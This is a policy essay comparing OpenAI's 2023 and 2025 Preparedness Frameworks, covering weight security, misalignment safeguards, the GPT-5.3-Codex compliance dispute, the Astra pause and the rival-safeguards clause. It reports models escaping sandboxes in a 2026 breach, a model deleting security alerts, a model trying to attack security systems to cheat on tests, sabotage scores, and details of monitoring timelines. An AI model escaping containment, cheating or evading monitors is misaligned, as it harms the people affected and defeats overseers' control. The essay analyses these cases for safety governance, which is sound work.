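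The list is less demanding than it looks, though. Most of it is ordinary good practice for any large technology company, and OpenAI applies the rule on strictly limited access to "all models, especially" High ones, so reaching High may change little. Some requirements are also loosely worded. Access to a High model "may require additional approvals", and the audits have no fixed interval. The strictest measure in the 2023 version, which was optional, allowed only a list of named people to see the weights and the algorithmic secrets behind them. It isn't on the mandatory list now.

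OpenAI also made the deadline less clear. A High model must have "appropriate security controls" during development, which seems at least as early as the 2023 deadline. But OpenAI no longer has to make forecasts or test a model at every doubling of effective compute, so it may not find out that a model is High until shortly before release, when the weights could already have spent months under weaker protection.

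### Protection against whom?

Neither framework specifies how capable an attacker the controls must withstand. In its 2023 example scenarios, OpenAI named foreign disinformation groups as the likely thieves of a highly persuasive model, which suggests that the relevant attackers depend on the danger the model poses. In 2025, OpenAI said it would write threat models covering outsiders and insiders, but it didn't say whether its defences had to stop a criminal gang, a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

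These attackers need very different defences. RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels in 2024. Only the highest is meant to stop the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. Zach Stein-Perlman, in his ailabwatch review, wanted OpenAI at least to plan for being able to reach that level. He also wanted it to say which attackers it expected to withstand and which it didn't, to report security incidents, and to make it very hard even for staff to download the weights. He found the 2025 list impossible to evaluate because it consists mostly of principles.

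If a foreign intelligence service bribed an engineer and copied a High model, the theft alone wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken either framework's rule, because the 2023 framework required controls "designed to help prevent" theft and the 2025 framework requires a set of practices.

Outsiders also have little evidence for checking compliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers security in two short paragraphs. It mentions access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, but gives no audit results and doesn't go through the required practices one by one. One sentence refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product released seven months earlier, so OpenAI probably reused the text. OpenAI may publish audit summaries elsewhere, which the framework would allow.

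### Models that cause harm without being told to

The 2023 framework has only one sentence about misalignment, and it applies only to models at the critical level. It required OpenAI to have "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start critical-risk tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". Stein-Perlman called the sentence "very frustrating". Taken literally, it required almost everything one could want for safety, but OpenAI didn't say what evidence would be dependable or how sure the company had to be. He concluded that OpenAI wasn't taking the sentence seriously.

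In 2025, OpenAI moved the duty down to the High level, at least for cybersecurity. It now requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI explained that a model skilled at hacking might break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) or disable the systems that monitor it. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other danger. This requirement is stricter than the 2023 release rule, which covered only external releases, but OpenAI didn't define "large-scale".

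The second new duty is in the table of Research Categories. If a model has long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a many-step task, such as a cyberattack, without direction) and is High in any Tracked Category, the listed response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. This could cover a High biology model, or a High self-improvement model, for which the main table lists only security controls. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that High self-improvement triggered these safeguards by itself. A model that does AI research inside the company would have many opportunities to sabotage it.

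OpenAI may argue in five ways that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm:

- The model can't act by itself.
- Its values keep it from causing harm, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect harmful actions and stop them.
- The system around the model gives it no means of doing serious damage.

As with misuse, one claim can be enough for each path to harm. Stein-Perlman was most worried about the claims based on values and on instructions, because OpenAI proposed to support them largely by observing how models behave. A model hiding its aims could behave well in every test and do something catastrophic only rarely, after testing ended. He thought oversight and limits on the system could work, but he expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. Even so, he considered the 2025 framework's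 attention to internal use much better than the one sentence in the 2023 version.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that carries out long coding tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

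The system card's introduction describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards". The card covers safeguards against misuse at length but presents no safeguards case for misalignment. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months. It did this asynchronously, reviewing actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI admitted that this could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

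In a note to the same passage, OpenAI explained why it thought no such report was due. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous. OpenAI promised to make this explicit in future versions of the framework, but it was still using the April 2025 version in September 2026.

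The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process, and that substitute tests and internal experts, including the SAG, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

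#### Two readings of the clause

The clause is in a table, where the row for High cybersecurity has separate columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk, and the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column, where it introduces the danger of a model escaping OpenAI's controls.

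On the Midas Project's reading, reaching the threshold is enough to trigger the safeguards. The security and misuse items in the same column apply to every High cyber model, and OpenAI didn't read an extra condition into those. The list of permitted claims also supports this reading. The first claim is that the model can't act by itself, and OpenAI suggests supporting it with tests of long-range autonomy. That claim would be almost useless if the duty applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy. The list makes much more sense if every High cyber model needs a case and a model without autonomy needs only a short one.

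OpenAI's reading starts from the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". Each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it, and the only risk there involving misalignment depends on autonomy, so without autonomy the misalignment safeguards would have nothing to minimize. Reading the columns together is reasonable, and it also makes the best sense of the table's row on self-improvement.

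The Midas Project's reading seems better because it gives every part of the text a purpose. The phrase about autonomy can explain why the safeguards matter. But Calvin went too far in denying the ambiguity. Stein-Perlman, who is very critical of OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 review that the safeguards might apply only together with autonomy and that "it's not clear". His remark doesn't help OpenAI much either, because it publicly identified the problem long before the company "recently" noticed it. OpenAI then resolved the ambiguity in its own favour on the day of the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule first.

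#### Did OpenAI comply on either reading?

If the duty applied, OpenAI probably didn't meet it. OpenAI's monitoring fell short by its own account, so the easiest way to comply would have been to show that the model couldn't act by itself. But OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy. It could also have argued that the word "large-scale" exempted it, but it didn't, and it described its monitoring as a large-scale system covering all internal use of Codex with standard tools. The duty concerns internal use rather than public release, so any breach may have begun before 5 February.

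On OpenAI's own reading, the answer depends on an ability that it couldn't measure well. The best published evidence for OpenAI comes from the security company Irregular, which gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from errors. It solved none of them. Other results in the same system card point the other way:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
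- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
- In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that collects security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. It was carrying out an attack as instructed, so this isn't evidence of misalignment, but it is the kind of skill that OpenAI feared in a misaligned model.
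- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored the model at 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research when told to, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model can't do. It also found that covert deception remained rare.

The two capabilities also overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity because it automates whole attacks, or just because it finds and exploits software flaws, which requires less autonomy. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, which makes it hard to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy. Because it was unsure about hacking, OpenAI assumed the model was High. It didn't take the same precaution with autonomy, even though its tests for that were worse.

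### What the Californian act adds

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Nolan, it requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Violations could cost a company millions of dollars. The act therefore makes a company's framework legally binding, but the company still writes it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the act requires companies to do little more than adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Vague wording may even protect a company by making a breach harder for the state to prove.

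In May 2026, OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act, so a similar dispute today would probably depend on that text. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project had made a second allegation against OpenAI. The group said the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its Astra models, including one on loss of control.

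The first allegation has no known outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state's later public actions have focused on the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. After the breach, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use. Pho (2026) reported that the act didn't cover the breach (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the act but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

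California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court accepts the claim that OpenAI misled the public, the company's safety promises could have legal consequences even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

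## When must development stop?

Both frameworks reserve their most drastic duty, to stop developing a model, for the Critical level. The 2023 framework already limited development as well as releases. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would require safeguards for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and added a requirement to halt development until it had specified a standard for such models. The framework still contained no such standard when Astra reached the Critical level in 2026.

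| Part of the duty | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development | Must bring the post-mitigation score down to high or below | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Vaguer |
| Order to stop | Applies while the post-mitigation score is critical | Applies until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Tightened for the first Critical model; loosened for later ones |
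| Models forecast to be Critical | Same duties as for critical models | Additional safeguards, but no clear order to halt | Loosened |
| Safety work during a stop | Allowed | No exception | Tightened |
| Evidence of alignment | "Dependable evidence" | An approach "robust" to misalignment | Vaguer, and probably loosened |
| Security against theft | Same rule as for high models | Controls that meet a Critical standard | New, but unwritten |
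| Updating the framework first | None | Expected before any model reaches Critical | New, but only an expectation |

### The 2023 limit on development

The 2023 framework allowed further development only if a model's post-mitigation score was high or lower. A model with critical capabilities could therefore stay in training if safeguards lowered its score by one level, to high. OpenAI could release the model if safeguards lowered its score by two levels, to medium.

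The duty began as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would become critical, and the safeguards had to be in place "by the time we reach that risk level". In the example scenario about cybersecurity, OpenAI acts before that deadline and stops training based on a forecast. But the scenario only illustrates the rule, so it is fairer to hold OpenAI to the rule's deadline.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a stop "should not preclude safety-enhancing development", so staff could presumably have kept training a model to refuse harmful requests. They could continue making the model more capable only if the company could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. OpenAI also called pausing a "last resort (but potentially necessary)". It dropped that remark in 2025 but still asked the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to recommend actions that are as "non-disruptive as possible".

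In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz worried that the critical thresholds seemed too high and that a mistake in setting them could be fatal. A duty to stop development is of little use if it begins after the model has become uncontrollable.

The scoring method, which repeated the danger tests, also could not measure protections outside the model, such as the sandbox, which is often the main protection for a model in training. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing a well-contained critical model or find another way to score it.

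### The 2025 order to halt

For all three Tracked Categories, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This is stricter than the 2023 rule in one way. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could continue developing a model that reached the critical level if excellent protections were already in place. The 2025 framework would require OpenAI to stop until it had specified the standard, with no exception for safety work.

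But the instruction to halt development appears only in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The main text requires safeguards during the development of Critical models and does not mention halting. OpenAI could argue that a guideline is not a commitment, although the word "halt" suggests a requirement.

The order to halt development also ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which means describing them, not building or testing them. It applies only once in each category, whereas the 2023 limit applied to every new model. After OpenAI specifies a Critical standard for cybersecurity, the clause cannot stop the next Critical cyber model, and the company would have to meet only the general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

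In April 2025, OpenAI had written a standard only for High models, which was understandable because it had not yet rated any model High. It said it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, and that update was the natural place to add the missing standard. The order to halt development covered the possibility that a model would become Critical before the update. ailabwatch called the framework "underspecified" when it came out, and that description fits the Critical level best.

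OpenAI also dropped its 2023 requirement for dependable evidence that a critical model is aligned. The 2025 text covers more threats, saying that the approach to Critical capabilities "will need to be robust" to malicious insiders, outsiders and misaligned models. But if OpenAI uses the same method as for High models, it can rely on a sandbox or monitoring instead of showing that the model is aligned.

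### From the Hugging Face breach to the release of Astra

The first pause came after an incident with a different model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

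OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece under tighter controls. Neither framework required this stop, because both limit development according to danger levels and neither requires a pause after a model escapes.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model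 delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

**18 August.** OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also described a new monitoring system:

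- Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern.
- For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the model could continue for about an hour.
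- The system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

The company also said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would evolve the document.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and revealed that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. Access to the most advanced cyber features would be narrower, going first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

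OpenAI released Astra within days. Mink, writing for the newsletter The Rundown, places the launch shortly before 6 September.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development but did not halt it. On 18 August, it said that some Astra training already met the new requirements. After the two-week pause, it continued with smaller-scale work. The large training run for future versions of the model resumed four days before OpenAI officially rated Astra Critical.

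News reports differed on what the framework required. According to Fortune, it had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's version is closer to the text of the halt clause. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI set out the Critical threshold in full but did not mention the clause, and called the framework "a guide".

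OpenAI could argue that the clause didn't apply until 1 September, because before then it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. For models merely forecast to reach Critical, the framework calls for additional safeguards and "extreme caution", which fits what OpenAI did in August. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out High capability. If it had followed the same practice with Astra, it would have treated the model as Critical on 7 August and stopped all further development.

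The two-week pause doesn't show that OpenAI was following the clause. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused after the breach to harden the training infrastructure. OpenAI might well have paused for that reason even if Astra had tested far below Critical.

CEO Sam Altman presented the slowdown as OpenAI keeping its word, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but Altman did not say so in that statement, and OpenAI later called Astra its most aligned model to date. Axios also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reversed roles. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious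 company in public, had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

The pause delayed OpenAI's largest run and part of Astra's development. Fortune described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The 2025 text called for more than this, but because it used the word "guidelines", OpenAI was not strictly obliged to do as much as it did.

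### Did OpenAI specify Critical standards first?

The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, so requirements in an internal document might be enough to end a halt. Some evidence suggests that such requirements existed. By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security rules for its research, with the strictest level for work involving Astra. It restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place.

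On 1 September, OpenAI also said that the safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These goals are close to a standard, but they include no threshold for judging whether safeguards meet them. OpenAI did not call these goals the Critical standard in any of its three announcements, or say that they satisfied the halt clause.

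On the most generous reading, OpenAI specified the standard before restarting its largest run. But it was still working out the security requirements in the weeks after the breach, and other work on Astra, including some training, continued during that time.

The lack of pass marks also makes the release decision hard to check. On tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards, including classifiers and the monitoring of high-risk users, have to deal with the remaining 8.5%. Readers can't tell from the framework whether 91.5% is enough for a Critical model, or whether 80% would have been.

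OpenAI had written that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update did not come in time, and OpenAI released Astra under the April 2025 text. Since "expect" is weaker than "will", OpenAI may not have broken a commitment. But readers in 2025 had good reason to think a Critical standard would exist by the time OpenAI needed one.

### What would the 2023 wording have required?

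Astra might not have been rated critical under the 2023 framework. OpenAI explained the rating by saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which follows the looser 2025 wording. One 2023 clause required exploiting "all software projects", and Astra fell far short of that. It would have had to qualify under the other clause, on carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal. It might have, since it built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. But testers aimed it at particular targets, and OpenAI did not say which clause it relied on.

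If Astra did qualify, the 2023 framework would have been more demanding in several ways.

The 2023 framework required safeguards to be ready by the time a model reached the critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI discovered the possible capability and then spent weeks moving work into more secure environments. It would have missed that deadline unless its existing protections were enough. The 2023 framework also required regular forecasts and tests at every doubling of effective compute, which might have given OpenAI more warning.

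Applied literally, the 2023 rule would probably have stopped Astra's training for longer than OpenAI actually did. It required OpenAI to stop any training that made Astra more capable until the post-mitigation score was "high" or below, but allowed safety work, such as training Astra to respect restrictions. OpenAI's main protections during training were isolation and monitoring, which the old tests could not measure. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its security requirements.

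On alignment, OpenAI's conduct was closer to the 2023 text than to the one in force. It held back the largest run partly to gather more evidence of alignment, and said it now required such evidence throughout training. In one experiment, it gave models some of the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the breach, along with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

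It's hard to say whether this counts as "dependable evidence" because OpenAI never defined the phrase. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that recognized the test might also behave better than usual. OpenAI treated alignment as one layer of protection and added a monitor that can stop Astra's actions after release.

The 2023 framework would have allowed release only with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, meaning the released version could do little more than speed up human attackers. A model that refuses most harmful cyber requests might meet that standard for ordinary users, but defenders with access to the advanced features can do far more. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that limiting a release to trusted parties could be an effective safeguard, so it could have defended the tiered release under the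 old rules too.

### The state of the rewrite

There was no sign of a Version 3 by early December 2026, nearly four months after OpenAI said it would update the framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* can't be that update, because OpenAI published it in May, before the Astra case, and left the Preparedness Framework in place.

OpenAI has instead described its new practices in separate posts. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how the company had built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from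 research to release.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, training work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, whereas the August procedure could take an hour. Staff still have to decide to give the order.

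The rules for when development must stop remain unsettled. In an essay on 6 September, Pachocki argued that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for developers to keep scaling at full speed for long, and called for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Mink pointed out that the essay gives no numerical trigger for a pause and no duration.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone had found or forecast a Critical capability. This is the most concrete proposal so far, and in that respect it would be stricter than either framework. But OpenAI called its guidelines for the documentation "initial" and full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it has not yet committed to stopping a run that lacks a full safety case.

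## May OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones?

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, subject to conditions. The 2023 framework had no such provision, so its limits on release and development stayed the same whatever other companies did. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rival systems already pose. It also made rivals' models a factor that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs when it decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both changes give OpenAI more discretion.

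### The clause and its conditions

The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system in a Tracked Category without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a system could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards in the same capability area. A rival's careless biology model would not justify weaker protection against hacking. There are three further conditions:

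- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI's announcement described a narrower trigger than the framework does. The line that Goldman and Kahn quoted from the announcement refers only to a developer that "releases a high-risk system", whereas under the framework, developing one is enough. An unreleased model can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed, but developers keep most of their internal protections secret, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm that a rival's were inadequate.

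OpenAI could most easily confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker if the rival published the weights of a High model, because no filters or bans would apply. The clause also makes the most sense in this case, because the rival couldn't recall the weights and the added danger would be permanent. A rival that offers a poorly protected model through its servers might fix the problem within weeks.

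OpenAI must acknowledge an adjustment, but it doesn't have to do so before the change takes effect, name the rival, or describe which safeguard it has weakened. It must also validate its claim to be more protective than the other developer, which would probably require identifying that developer to someone. However, OpenAI might share that information only with a government agency or an auditor, because the clause doesn't specify who must receive it.

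There is also no end date. If the rival later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have no explicit duty to restore its own.

### The second route

The SAG judges safeguards by the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate the baseline, OpenAI reviews other companies' models that have crossed its capability thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does this in every sufficiency decision, and the clause's conditions do not appear there.

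| | Marginal-risk clause | Baseline risk in the SAG's review |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Deployed a model that has crossed a threshold |
| Evidence OpenAI needs | Rigorous confirmation | A review, using any public evidence of safeguards |
| Limit on overall risk | No meaningful increase | None stated |
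| Public acknowledgement | Required | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with the rival | OpenAI must stay more protective | None stated |

One could read the two provisions together, so that the baseline helps the SAG estimate risk but OpenAI must still use the clause whenever it wants to require less. This reading is safer and follows the usual principle that a specific rule outweighs a general one. But the change log suggests that OpenAI meant something broader. It describes a "focus on marginal risk", including "other systems available on the market", and separately mentions an approach for cases where another developer releases a High or Critical system. On this reading, the SAG routinely considers how much a model adds to existing dangers.

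The SAG could then decide that a rival's model had already made an attack so easy that modest safeguards were enough, and nobody would have to call this an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for deploying major releases. That reasoning should include the baseline if it affected the decision, but OpenAI may summarize or redact what it publishes.

This also weakens the benefit of the fixed 2021 baseline for High biology models. OpenAI decides how much protection such a model needs based on the world as it is now. If many poorly protected models were released, OpenAI's next model would still be rated High, but OpenAI might not have to protect it as much.

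### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose OpenAI and one rival offer equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table uses invented figures to show the chance of a severe attack in a given year, depending on each company's safeguards.

| | Rival's safeguards are strong | Rival's safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards are strong | 1.2% | 3.0% |
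| OpenAI's safeguards are weak | 3.0% | 3.1% |

If the rival's safeguards are strong, OpenAI's own make a large difference:

- 3.0% − 1.2% = 1.8 percentage points

If the rival's are weak, most attackers whom OpenAI turns away simply use the other model, and the same safeguards achieve very little:

- 3.1% − 3.0% = 0.1 percentage points

Once both companies have weak safeguards, either one would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points if it strengthened its own, while strengthening both would reduce it by 1.9 points. An analyst who took the second baseline for granted would call OpenAI's safeguards nearly pointless, and the rival could reach the same conclusion about its own. If each company considered only the effect of acting alone, both would overlook almost all of the benefit of acting together.

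The result also depends on how capable the rival's model is. Suppose it is rated High but is much less useful to an attacker than OpenAI's, so that its weak safeguards raise the yearly risk only to 1.5% while OpenAI's safeguards stay strong. If OpenAI then weakened its safeguards and the risk rose to 3.0%, the adjustment would have doubled it. Both models would still be rated High, because that rating covers everything from a model that has barely crossed the threshold to one just short of Critical.

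### The case for the clause

Safeguards also hinder some people who mean no harm. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the model completed only 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards. Security staff use these exploits to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently they should fix it. For vetted defenders with Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed 92%. If attackers could already get this help from a rival without safeguards, refusing it to ordinary defenders might leave everyone less safe.

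Those figures also weaken the argument. OpenAI recovered most of the lost usefulness by checking who its users were, without needing a rival's bad behaviour as a reason. Trusted access won't help every legitimate user, but a company that can use it to recover usefulness has less need to lower its safeguards.

Mowshowitz thought the clause could also improve incentives if everyone agreed on which capabilities were dangerous. A developer that gained customers by being reckless would lose some of its advantage once competitors could lower their safeguards too. OpenAI would also be telling the public that another company was acting irresponsibly, which he considered the best part of the clause.

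He worried that OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially when the competitor's models were well behind its own. He also thought that taking the precautions was probably in OpenAI's own interest. Reckless behaviour by Meta, xAI or DeepSeek would not make the same behaviour a good idea for OpenAI, and he wanted a solid business case as well.

### How critics and the press read it

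Two critics told Goldman and Kahn that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risks, said that the race was "speeding up" and that companies were openly trying to build uncontrollable AI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing OpenAI said about AI safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure rather than safety governed its decisions.

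Neither of their quoted comments addresses the conditions, and Goldman and Kahn's article doesn't mention them. Marcus is right that OpenAI made a safety requirement depend on its competitors. But losing customers to a rival doesn't meet any of the conditions, and he described the clause as though competitive pressure alone could invoke it.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, not abandon them. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to release a Critical model whenever it judges the safeguards sufficient, even if no rival has done so. It released Astra on this basis.

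The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI could adjust its requirements "provided that overall risk levels do not increase". That condition is slightly stricter than the one in the framework, which rules out only a *meaningful* increase.

### Do the conditions prevent a race to the bottom?

OpenAI may use the clause only if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. If all developers adopted the clause and measured safeguards on a single agreed scale, no two of them could use it against each other, and the least protective developer couldn't use it at all. OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a rival with weaker ones, but it couldn't lower them first or go below the rival's level.

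OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a lot under this condition, because "more protective" is a relative standard. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very few. Every developer with such a clause could end up with safeguards only slightly better than the worst developer's. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company would apply it to its own change. In the invented example, if five more developers weakened their safeguards and each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance, they would together raise it by half a percentage point, and each could say that its own contribution wasn't meaningful.

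In practice there is no agreed scale. One company may have better filters and another may check its customers' identities more carefully, and each could sincerely believe that the other was the reckless one. Mowshowitz saw this problem and suggested several changes:

- OpenAI should name the other developer and explain what it is doing that OpenAI had promised not to do.
- OpenAI should explain why this raises the risk so much that it feels compelled to break its promise.
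- OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's.
- OpenAI's protections should clearly include everything the rival does, and more.
- A trusted third party, or something similar, should make the comparison.

The requirement to include all of the rival's protections would solve the problem of mutual accusations, because two companies can't each do everything the other does and more. The limit on capability would deal with a rival whose model is far behind. Without a third party, though, OpenAI would still confirm the rival's conduct, assess the overall risk and decide whose safeguards are better, as it does under the current clause, and it has a commercial interest in all three judgments. The clause's only check on these judgments is the duty to share validating information, which doesn't require anyone to agree with OpenAI.

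The conditions therefore partly address the worry that developers will cite one another to justify weaker safeguards. They would make it embarrassing for OpenAI to invoke the clause openly without justification. They would do little to prevent a sincere but self-serving judgement, and nothing to prevent a decision in which the SAG relied on the baseline instead.

### Similar clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

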